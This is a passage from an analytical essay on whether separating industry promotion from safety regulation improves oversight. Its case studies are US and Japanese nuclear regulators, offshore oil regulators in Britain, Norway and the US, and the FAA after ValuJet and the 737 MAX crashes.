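In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break. The result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents, although the model was too unlike a power reactor to prove that real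 emergency cooling systems would fail.

The AEC feared that news of the tests would slow licensing and threaten funding for the breeder, so it tried to keep them quiet and withheld information even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it published interim standards for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The standards limited how much heat reactors could produce, which forced some utilities to run their plants at lower power. But the Union of Concerned Scientists called the standards vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had doubts about them. The AEC then held hearings that took 135 days over a year and a half and led to small but important changes.

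Promotion seems to have damaged the AEC's honesty more than its standards in this case. The secrecy and haste were meant to prevent delay, but they helped cause a long public fight. The AEC also interpreted its duties under a new environmental law narrowly, partly to avoid delays, but in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that this made a mockery of the law. The ruling delayed pending licences by about two years, according to Longstreth and colleagues.

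The AEC changed course before Congress changed its mandate. In October 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders not to expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles. He said the agency should act as a referee serving the public.

### Two reasons for the 1974 split

The AEC was broken up partly because critics distrusted it, comparing it to a fox guarding a henhouse, and partly because President Nixon wanted more nuclear power sooner. In April 1973 he asked for simpler licensing to avoid unreasonable delays, according to *Recent effective and proposed improvements in the nuclear power plant licensing process*. After the Arab oil embargo began later that year, he asked Congress for a new agency that could focus on licensing. The official title of U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) gives "more efficient management" as the law's aim.

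The act created the NRC to regulate, and the Energy Research and Development Administration to develop nuclear power and other sources of energy. A Senate report on the bill said that the NRC would have only regulatory responsibilities. Both agencies opened in January 1975, and the development agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the NRC and the Department of Energy both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. In 2024, Ezell and colleagues relied on the Senate report when they advised that the NRC's revised mission statement could not make it a promoter.

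In *Pacific Gas & Elec. v. Energy Resources Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what did and did not change when nuclear promotion was separated from safety. California had stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had a proven way to dispose of their waste. Two utilities argued that this obstructed Congress's goal of developing nuclear power. The state replied that the uncertainty about waste made nuclear plants a bad investment, and that states had always decided which power stations they needed.

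The Court agreed with the utilities that Congress still wanted to promote nuclear power. The split was meant to stop promotion from compromising safety, and Congress had continued to support the industry afterward, for example by extending the law that limited companies' liability for accidents. But California still won, because Congress had left states free to reject nuclear plants for economic reasons. The NRC's approval meant only that a plant was safe enough to build.

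After 1974, the NRC judged safety, another federal agency promoted the technology, and the states decided whether they wanted the electricity. This resembles the arrangement with two advocates and a referee, except that the NRC decided on individual safety rules itself.

### Three Mile Island and the stricter NRC

The NRC took over the AEC's licensing and rulemaking, and at first did both in much the same way. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radiation escaped.

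For years, regulators had worried mainly about a break in a large pipe and paid much less attention to small faults and human error. Nobody had collected reports of similar malfunctions at other plants. These failures did not obviously come from a wish to help the industry, since an agency devoted entirely to safety can also focus on the wrong kind of accident.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its 1979 report criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. It also found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top" (quoted in Longstreth et al.). Congress had changed the agency's purpose, but many of its staff had learned their jobs at the AEC.

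The multitask model suggests that the NRC may also have focused on licensing because licences are easy to count. If so, removing the promotion duty would have solved only part of the problem.

The NRC became much stricter after the accident. It stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, tightened the training and testing of operators, and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. It also required utilities to plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. But it still approved reactors, giving full-power licences to more than 40 in the nine years after August 1980.

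Plant operators complained in a 1981 survey that the large number of new orders and reports distracted them from running their plants safely. By the late 1990s the NRC faced criticism from both sides. In 1997 Congress's auditors accused it of tolerating declining performance at some plants. The next year Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it adopted more flexible rules that concentrated on the largest risks. The NRC said it was already developing such rules, and in 2000 it introduced a system that grades problems by how much they matter to safety. Both the industry and a former safety director at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the system.

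Domenici's pressure may have improved regulation. American reactors ran just over 60 per cent of the time in the 1980s and more than 90 per cent by 2000. But utilities deserve much of the credit for that increase, and running more of the time does not necessarily mean a reactor is safe from a meltdown.

### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978. The NRC opened in 1975, and its critics point out that the first reactor it licensed from start to finish, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, did not enter commercial operation until 2023. If the NRC's safety-only mandate caused that gap, it may have been one of the most expensive wrongful restrictions on record.

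Regulation appears to have slowed construction. The first reactor at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania received its construction permit in 1970 and its operating licence six years later. The second received its permit in 1974 and its licence thirteen years later, after a period in which the NRC changed its requirements in the wake of the Three Mile Island accident. Even before the accident, a new plant took 10 to 12 years to complete, according to *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative*. Schlesinger, by then Carter's energy secretary, largely blamed officials and objectors for utilities' reluctance to build.

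But utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident and the stricter rules that followed it. Electricity use had long grown by roughly 7 per cent a year, doubling about every ten years, but after the oil crisis growth fell by more than half. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1973 expecting demand to double in ten years would have seen demand rise by only about a third if growth had been 3 per cent a year. It would have had good reason to cancel the reactor or build it slowly, whatever the NRC did.

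Early prices had also been misleadingly low. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices to win customers, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Part of the later rise in prices came from the end of those discounts. Utilities then ordered much larger reactors than anyone had experience running, and these proved harder to build and operate than expected.

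The blame can't be divided between regulation and finance, because each made the other worse. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion when construction begins and pays nothing back until the reactor opens. If construction takes thirteen years instead of six, the debt grows by an extra $400 million at 4 per cent interest, but by $1.7 billion at 10 per cent. The same delay costs about four times as much when interest rates are high, as they were around 1980.

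Regulation therefore probably explains much of the cost of finishing plants already under construction, while weak demand better explains why utilities had stopped ordering new ones. Neither is much evidence about the NRC's mandate. Permits had already become much slower under the AEC, which had a duty to promote nuclear power.

### Japan's regulator inside the energy ministry

Japan tried a weaker form of separation. From 2001 its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was a distinct body within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials could move between the agency and the rest of the ministry. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office gave advice.

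In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Prime Minister Naoto Kan soon called for moving the safety agency out of the ministry. Carrigan compares Japan's arrangement with the AEC's, and notes that critics thought it had made the agency less willing to supervise the industry.

Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, led by the doctor Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, the plant's owner. The safety agency and Tepco had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but the agency had not forced Tepco to prepare for one. The agency had also failed to pass on American measures, adopted after the September 2001 attacks, that might have helped the plant's staff cope.

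The inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. It blamed the agency's place in the ministry and its lack of expertise, which left it dependent on the companies. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry, had behaved no better. In the early 1990s it asked utilities to help explain why they need not prepare for a long loss of power. Moving the safety agency to another ministry might therefore have achieved little unless it had also gained more expert staff.

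Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the Environment Ministry. Its staff are in principle barred from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Ezell and colleagues note that its mission statement calls for "rigorous and reliable" regulation. In July 2013 it introduced much tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis, terrorist attacks and severe accidents. Existing reactors had to meet them before restarting, and there was no test like the one in the American backfit rule of whether an upgrade justifies its cost.

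Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. None ran between September 2013 and August 2015, when the first restarted under the new standards. Fourteen had restarted by the end of 2024, and a fifteenth followed in January 2026. In November 2024 the authority formally rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

The authority was only partly responsible for the slow pace. The reactor that restarted in January 2026, at Tepco's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, had passed its main safety review in 2017. The authority then barred the plant from operating between 2021 and 2023 because of security failures, and Tepco still needed local politicians to agree to the restart. Courts also stopped reactors at other plants after the authority had approved them. A regulator with a duty to promote nuclear power could have reviewed applications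 faster, but it couldn't have overruled judges or governors.

In 2023 Japan's parliament gave some power back to the energy ministry. The rules after Fukushima had limited reactors to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20. The new law moved decisions on operating lifetimes to the ministry, which can now add back years that a reactor spent idle for reasons such as safety reviews or court orders. The Nuclear Regulation Authority must still check each reactor's safety after 30 years and at least every ten years after that, and it can stop a reactor that fails. Its commissioners endorsed the change four to one. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific evidence justified the change and that it would not make reactors safer.

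A fixed limit on how long reactors can run protects the public if inspectors miss signs of ageing. The law's supporters can argue that how long the country needs a reactor is a question of energy policy, and that the authority should judge only safety. But by moving the limit to the ministry, parliament made this protection depend partly on a body that wants reactors to keep running.

### Deaths from dearer electricity

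Closing reactors can also kill people. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, examines this risk in Japan. After the accident, Japanese utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions, and generally rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. The paper uses these differences to estimate how far the price increases reduced electricity use, and whether more people died in very cold weather as a result.

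They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have about 28 per cent of its population. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the total would be about 4,600. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima. They did not count any deaths from the extra air pollution, so the shutdown could have caused more deaths than they estimated.

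These deaths should not be attributed to a safety-only mandate. Reactors began closing in 2011, while the old safety agency was still part of the energy ministry. As each reactor stopped for routine maintenance, politicians and local communities were unwilling to let it restart. The new authority did not open until September 2012, and its standards applied only in the last year and a half of the period studied. Measuring the mandate's effect would require an estimate of how many more reactors a regulator with a duty to promote nuclear power would have restarted, and how soon, which the study does not provide.

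The deaths still matter. A safety regulator could count them as a harm without having a duty to promote anything, just as it could count the road deaths in the dispute over infant seats.

### Separating the mandate from the accident

The main changes in the two countries came in this order:

| Change | Regulator's purpose | Main pressure at the time | How regulation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1975 | Promotion removed | Public distrust and the energy crisis | Little at first |
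| US, 1979 | Same | Three Mile Island | Much stricter |
| US, 1998–2000 | Same | Threat to the budget | More flexible, with a focus on large risks |
| Japan, 2012–13 | New regulator, outside the energy ministry | Fukushima | Much stricter |
| Japan, 2023 | Safety, but no longer lifetime limits | Energy costs and climate policy | Longer lifetimes possible |

American nuclear regulation changed most after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although the regulator's mandate stayed the same. This suggests that the accident mattered more than the separation of safety from promotion four years earlier. But the separation may have affected how the NRC responded. When tests cast doubt on emergency cooling in 1971, the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, and it might also have played down the lessons of Three Mile Island if it had still been the regulator. Four years is also a short time for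 a new agency to replace its staff and change their habits.

For Japan, the effect of the accident can't be separated from the effect of the new regulator's safety-only mandate. Within eighteen months, the accident turned the public against nuclear power, discredited the old regulator and led to the new one. Even a regulator with a duty to promote nuclear power would probably have become stricter. The NRC also had a safety-only mandate after Fukushima, but it decided not to require the filtered vents that Japan required for Fukushima-type reactors.

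Accidents are a poor way to compare the old and new regulators, partly because their causes can go back to a previous agency. The AEC approved construction of the Three Mile Island reactor in 1969 and the NRC let it operate in 1978, so the accident there, four years after the split, doesn't show which agency was better at preventing accidents. Internal records are more useful. In 1956 Vance openly gave the reactor programme as a reason to accept uncertainty about safety, and the AEC later moved money from safety research to the breeder. Researchers can check whether these specific effects of having two jobs disappear when one job is removed.

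Japan's 2023 law could be a better test than its 2012 reform, because no new nuclear accident prompted it. Researchers could compare how the energy ministry and the safety authority treat the same ageing reactor, but they will have to wait until 2034, when Takahama 1, Japan's oldest operating reactor, reaches 60 years of operation.

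## Offshore oil and aviation after accidents led to reform

Britain, Norway and the United States have each taken responsibility for offshore safety away from officials who also wanted the oil produced. Norway's reform, unlike the other two, did not follow a disaster, so it is the easiest to separate from public reaction to an accident. In American aviation, Congress instead rewrote the regulator's purpose in 1996 and left its structure unchanged.

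### Britain after Piper Alpha

In the 1980s Britain's Department of Energy decided who could drill in the North Sea, encouraged production and inspected platforms for safety. A government committee reviewed this arrangement in 1980 and recommended keeping it. The committee's trade union members dissented and wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to take over safety.

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform's written permit system should have warned the night shift about the missing valve.

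Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the department had too few inspectors and that their visits were too superficial to test how well a company managed safety. One inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the accident and missed the faults in its permit system. Cullen argued for moving safety to the HSE largely on grounds of competence. He wanted each company to show in a written "safety case" that it had identified and controlled the major hazards on its platform, and the HSE already judged similar documents from chemical plants on land.

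The HSE took over in April 1991 and hired many more offshore staff, and safety cases became compulsory soon afterwards. No later accident on a British platform has been nearly as severe as Piper Alpha, but accidents of that size are too rare to prove much. Oil and gas leaks are common enough to track, and the HSE recorded 61 major or significant ones in 2008–09, its lowest total up to then, and 85 the following year. But its detailed count began only in October 1992, so there is no comparable figure for the years when the department regulated safety. Britain also changed the regulator, the rules and the number of inspectors at almost the same time, so nobody can say how much each change helped.

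### Norway's split without a disaster

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, founded in the 1970s, had to help the country get the most value from its oil and supervise safety. Responsibility for safety passed to the labour ministry in 1979, so the directorate's safety and resource departments answered to different ministers. Lindøe and Olsen (2009), in *Conflicting goals and mixed roles in risk regulation*, describe the directorate as a strong and independent regulator. After a blowout in 1977 and the capsizing of the Alexander Kielland platform in 1980, which killed 123 people, the directorate developed a system in which companies check their own safety under official supervision.

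In 2001 the directorate ended the division of labour between its two departments and put all its staff into small, largely self-managing teams. Its head argued that good safety also raised revenue. But Lindøe and Olsen found that companies struggled to understand the new structure and began to lose trust in the directorate. The conflicts between production and safety remained, and small teams or even individual employees now had to resolve them.

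The government wanted each of its inspectorates to have one clear role, so in January 2004 it moved safety into a new Petroleum Safety Authority. Lindøe and Olsen thought the split reasonable but doubted it would remove the underlying dilemma. The directorate's head likewise said of the dilemma that "one cannot organise away from it".

Large gas leaks on Norwegian installations fell from roughly 40 a year at the start of the decade to 10 in 2007, then rose again to around 15. It is unclear how much the new authority contributed to the decline, because the oil companies had launched a joint campaign against leaks in 2003, before the split. The authority was also less than a year old when a serious gas blowout occurred at the Snorre A platform in November 2004, so it bears little blame for that accident.

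Giving the authority a single purpose didn't make it strict. In 2019 Norway's Auditor General found that companies had sometimes failed to correct problems inspectors pointed out, and that the authority had been slow to use its stronger powers. Norway's system relies heavily on trust between companies, unions and the regulator, and the split didn't change that.

### Three jobs at the Minerals Management Service

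The US Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased the federal seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and regulated their safety. The law it administered calls for "expeditious and orderly development" of the seabed, subject to environmental safeguards. MMS was therefore a dual-mandate regulator in its offshore work.

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed, failed to seal the well, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had estimated that a large spill from the group of leases that included this well would most likely be 4,600 barrels.

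President Obama appointed a national commission, which concluded that MMS had always had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. More drilling meant more revenue, and strict safety rules could slow drilling. The commission also found that MMS lacked money, technical expertise and adequate rules. In *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, the law professor Peter Honigsberg (2011) also blamed the conflict between MMS's roles, noting that MMS had granted hundreds of exemptions from its own regulations and let companies draft rules that suited them.

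The most detailed evidence is in a document by staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010). It describes a series of warnings about shear rams, the blades in a blowout preventer that cut through the drill pipe and close the well. A 2001 report for MMS concluded that every deepwater preventer should have two sets, and a 2002 report painted a "grim picture" of how often they worked. MMS rewrote its drilling rules in 2003 but did not require a second set. It told companies to show in their permit applications that their rams could cut the pipe, but the engineer who reviewed applications in New Orleans later testified that nobody had ever told him to look for this.

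MMS had also considered setting rules for how companies cement their wells. An association of 70 operators opposed detailed requirements, and MMS left the matter to an industry committee. In the same year, MMS exempted most companies in the Gulf from describing how a blowout might unfold, so BP's exploration plan for the well contained no such description.

### The acoustic trigger

An acoustic trigger lets a crew close the blowout preventer by sending sound through the water, even if an explosion has cut the cables between the rig and the seabed. One cost about $500,000, roughly what BP paid per day to hire the Deepwater Horizon. Around 2000, MMS considered requiring acoustic triggers as a backup. Drilling companies questioned their cost and effectiveness, and consultants advised against them partly because they were expensive. MMS decided that rigs had other backups and left the triggers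 optional.

The decision looks worse because MMS had reason to doubt the other backups. In March 2003, consultants warned that remotely operated underwater vehicles had to be able to supply enough pressure to cut the pipe. MMS did not change its rules in response, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. After the explosion in 2010, the rig's automatic backups and the underwater vehicles all failed to seal the well.

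But an acoustic trigger probably wouldn't have stopped the spill. It would have sent another command to the same shear rams, and later tests found that the drill pipe had buckled and moved partly out of the blades' path. The trigger's absence is better evidence of how MMS made decisions than of what caused the disaster.

MMS's mixed mandate also probably does not explain its decision to leave acoustic triggers optional. Norway had in effect required them since the early 1990s, when its regulator, like MMS, had goals other than safety and was responsible for getting the most value from the country's oil. The American bureau that inherited MMS's safety work was devoted to safety, but when it rewrote the rules in 2016, it required a second set of shear rams and still left acoustic triggers optional.

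### Carrigan's defence of the structure

Carrigan found that multiple-purpose regulators did worse on average, and he used MMS as his main case study. But he doubts that collecting revenue made MMS lax about safety, because the staff who collected revenue barely worked with those who oversaw safety. In 2008, 56 per cent of MMS's accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and fewer than 1 per cent in Louisiana, while 69 per cent of its engineers and investigators were in Louisiana and 5 per cent in Colorado.

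The two groups cooperated so badly that safety staff hindered revenue collection. When a company corrected its production figures, offshore staff often failed to send the corrections to their colleagues in Colorado, who then couldn't check whether the company had paid enough. An offshore division that put revenue first would presumably have shared the corrections.

Carrigan also points out that Interior had already tried dividing offshore work between agencies. Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management prepared and sold leases, while the Geological Survey supervised drilling and collected royalties. Members of Congress complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". The Geological Survey, an agency of scientists, collected royalties so poorly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. Interior created MMS to solve both problems by combining leasing with safety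 oversight and giving revenue collection its own specialist staff.

In Carrigan's account, politicians and the public did more than the agency's structure to weaken safety regulation. Congress paid close attention to missing royalties and little to the risk of a blowout. MMS officials testified at 35 congressional hearings between 1998 and 2009, excluding budget hearings, and none dealt with safety regulation. In May 2001 President Bush ordered agencies to speed up energy projects and to report how new rules might reduce energy supplies. Public support for more production had also been growing for years. Carrigan argues in *Reform in Real Time* that even the spill interrupted this trend only briefly, and that attention had returned to energy costs before BP capped the well.

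### Testing the defence

The evidence on revenue is convincing for inspectors and engineers, but less so for senior officials. Carrigan accepts that these officials, who oversaw both jobs, may have sacrificed safety. In 2008 companies bid a record $3.7 billion in the lease sale that included BP's well, and Interior Secretary Dirk Kempthorne said that MMS had "won the championship". In the multitask model, visible success of this kind draws effort away from safety, since preventing a blowout earns no such praise.

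The defence is also much stronger on revenue than on leasing. The staff who leased the seabed worked closely with those who regulated drilling on it, and Carrigan himself thinks combining leasing and regulation made it easier for MMS to favour development when politicians wanted more oil. Politics and structure are therefore compatible explanations. A president can put pressure on any regulator, but pressure to lease more seabed reaches the safety staff directly when the same managers run both programmes.

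Scandals at MMS don't settle the question. The worst misconduct was on the revenue side, where officials accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. But safety staff in Lake Charles, Louisiana, also accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets from companies until about 2007. The national commission's lawyers looked for ethical lapses that might have caused the blowout and found none, according to a passage quoted by Bud's Offshore Energy.

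A shared budget may have linked the two jobs more closely than geography did. The budget for MMS's offshore division fell by 38 per cent in real terms between 1983 and 1997, and funding for its regulatory programme fell by 24 per cent. Revenue staff grew by almost half over the same period. In years when a House oversight committee questioned MMS about revenue, the revenue division's budget grew by about $9 million more than the offshore division's. Carrigan takes this rivalry as evidence that the two divisions were not working together to maximise revenue. But if problems with royalties took money away from safety because one agency's budget covered both, then combining the two jobs harmed safety, even if inspectors never considered royalties.

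The yearly figures can't prove that one budget caused the other to fall, since both followed long trends. In 1997 Congress let MMS spend some of the rent from leases that weren't yet producing on its core offshore work. This ended the cuts, and by 2009 the regulatory budget had grown by 28 per cent, although critics saw the arrangement as giving the regulator a stake in drilling.

That budget was still far too small. In 2010 MMS had about 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf, nearly the same number as in 1985. Over that time, the number of producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet grew from 65 to 602. Even a regulator concerned only with safety would have struggled with the same budget.

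### The American split and the 2026 merger

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS on 19 May 2010, while oil was still flowing. Revenue collection moved to a new office that October. Leasing and safety took a year longer to separate because their work was closely connected. In October 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety.

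The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Oil and Gas Management* that key challenges remained after the separation. In 2016 it found that BSEE's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in oversight, including outdated procedures for investigating accidents, and in 2017 it called for stronger commitment from the bureau's leaders. By contrast, the National Academy of Public Administration (2017) concluded that BSEE had made significant progress, with better management and modern rules. BSEE had commissioned that review, so the GAO is more independent, but both could be right if the bureau was improving from a low starting point.

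The accident figures are no more encouraging. BSEE acknowledged in 2015 that companies were losing control of wells about as often as before the disaster, with eight cases in 2013 and seven in 2014. These numbers are small and cover very different kinds of wells. The absence of another disaster like Deepwater Horizon is also weak evidence that the reforms worked, because MMS had gone 28 years without one.

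Offshore safety records were better in countries with separated regulators, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of separation. The national commission found that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. But Britain and Norway also made companies justify their own safety systems, while MMS mostly checked equipment against detailed rules, and that may explain more of the difference than separation does.

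Salazar had made the split by order rather than through a new act of Congress, so another secretary could reverse it. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, which puts leasing and safety back into one bureau but keeps revenue separate. According to the order, the split duplicated management and computer systems and made it harder to move experts where they are needed. The order also links the merger to the administration's policy of "energy dominance".

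The industry made a similar case in April, when Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, said in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that having two agencies administer the same statute can cause inconsistencies and delays. Offshore regulation drew the same complaint before 1982. Opponents, including NRDC in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, object that the merger restores a dangerous conflict of interest. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated offshore regulation after the disaster have warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight.

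In defence of the merger, the order states that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operational failures, not the organisation of MMS. That is a fair account of what caused the blowout, but it omits the national commission's finding about MMS's incentives. The Department of the Interior has also kept revenue and safety apart, though Carrigan found that they hardly affected each other, and has recombined leasing and safety, where he thought the conflict was more real. His work does support the claim that leasing and safety need close coordination.

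The merger's effect on safety will be hard to isolate because staffing and funding are changing too. Northey and Stevenson (2026) reported in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that both bureaus had already lost scores of employees by April. The administration has proposed cutting their combined staff by another 20 per cent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, and a House spending bill would cut BSEE's budget by 11 per cent. If safety gets worse, defenders of the merger can blame the cuts, and critics will say that a separate safety bureau would have resisted them.

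### The duty to promote air commerce

Congress created what is now the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. It directed the new agency both to make flying safer and to "encourage and foster the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce".

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators, which can become extremely hot, and labelled them empty. They started a fire in a cargo hold that had no smoke detector or extinguisher. The NTSB blamed the contractor, ValuJet's poor supervision of it, and the FAA. After a cargo fire in 1988 the NTSB had asked the FAA to require detectors and extinguishers in such holds, but the FAA had refused because it thought the costs outweighed the benefits.

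The FAA had also failed to keep up with ValuJet's growth from two aircraft to about fifty in less than three years. In February 1996 some FAA staff suggested that the airline should have to qualify for its licence again, but their superiors did not act before the crash. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña then assured the public that ValuJet was safe. Five weeks later the FAA found serious deficiencies and the airline stopped flying. Peña asked Congress to make safety the FAA's single primary mission.

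Congress did so in October 1996, in a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate". It changed less than the title suggests.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Regulate air commerce in the way that best promotes its development and safety | Regulate it in the way that best promotes safety |
| Promote, encourage and develop civil aeronautics | Encourage and develop civil aeronautics |
| Encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce | Encourage the development of civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |
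| No explicit ranking among these considerations | Safety and security are the highest priorities |

The FAA lost its duty to promote the business of flying, but it must still encourage the development of aviation as long as safety comes first. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety.

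In 1998 the FAA required fire detectors and extinguishers in the cargo holds that lacked them, which it had earlier refused to do. The agency also reversed its refusal to require infant seats, but that reversal did not last. The FAA's new mandate may have helped bring about the cargo hold rule, but the crash had also added 110 deaths to the benefits side of the calculation, and the main airlines had already agreed to install the equipment.

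The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, according to a joint safety team formed by the government and the industry. The team collected accident data and agreed on improvements that airlines often adopted voluntarily. If the team deserves much of the credit, then close cooperation with industry, which critics of dual-mandate regulators tend to distrust, helped to save lives.

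### The 737 MAX after the mandate changed

Even without a promotion duty, close cooperation with industry could weaken oversight. In 2003 the FAA began a programme that encouraged staff to treat airlines as customers. A few years later Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, and an FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying them. The case became public in 2008, after FAA inspectors complained to Congress.

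The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, were far worse, killing a total of 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor, and in both crashes that sensor was wrong. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA that pilots' manuals didn't need to mention the software.

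After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee found that Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. That promise gave Boeing a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor change.

The FAA relied on Boeing employees to do much of the checking. It has never had enough staff to review every part of an aircraft, so it has long delegated certification work to manufacturers' engineers. But under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, its engineers doing this work began reporting to Boeing managers instead of directly to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical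 experts.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came five months after the first.

By then, promoting aviation had not been the FAA's job for 22 years. The pressure came from Boeing's schedule, the FAA's dependence on Boeing's expertise, and Congress, which had repeatedly told the FAA to delegate more and certify faster. President Trump signed the latest such law 24 days before the first crash. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes letting private firms compete to regulate AI under government supervision, and cites the crashes as an example of the limits of sharing regulation between public and private bodies.

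Delegation is a simpler explanation than the survival of the FAA's old promotional culture. An official who can't check a company's analysis has to trust it, whatever the law says about promotion. The old culture may have survived, as the Kemeny commission found it had at the nuclear regulator after Three Mile Island, and the wording that Congress kept in 1996 may have encouraged it. But by 2018 few of the people who had shaped the FAA's culture before 1996 were still in charge.

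Congress responded in 2020 by letting the FAA approve the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf and by making it illegal to interfere with them. These changes addressed aircraft design more than manufacturing. The panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024 came loose because Boeing workers had not put back four bolts. The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, admitted that his agency had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. He sent more inspectors to the factories and limited production to 38 aircraft a month.

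The FAA relaxed these restrictions in the autumn of 2025. It let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for new aircraft, in alternate weeks, and raised the production limit to 42 a month. This alternation, a little like the rotation of state and federal bank examiners, lets the FAA compare the aircraft Boeing certifies with those its own inspectors certify.

The FAA has a different conflict because it both runs air traffic control and regulates its safety. This conflict emerged after a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The FAA's own data showed that helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in about three years. In January 2026 the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and for failing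 to act on the evidence. Removing a promotion duty could not have prevented this conflict, which arose because the FAA was overseeing its own work.

### What the mandate can explain

The failures in these two industries have different likely causes, and only some of them involve a duty to promote or develop an industry.

| Failure | Most likely causes | Role of the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Poor inspections of Piper Alpha | Too few inspectors, weak methods | Possible, but not the inquiry's main point |
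| MMS not requiring a second shear ram or cementing rules | Deference to industry, political demand for oil | Probably contributed |
| MMS leaving acoustic triggers optional | Cost, doubts about reliability | Little |
| Too few American offshore inspectors | Budgets set by Congress | Indirect, through competition with revenue work |
| Slow action on ValuJet | Rapid growth of the airline, weak follow-up | Plausible, especially in Peña's public defence |
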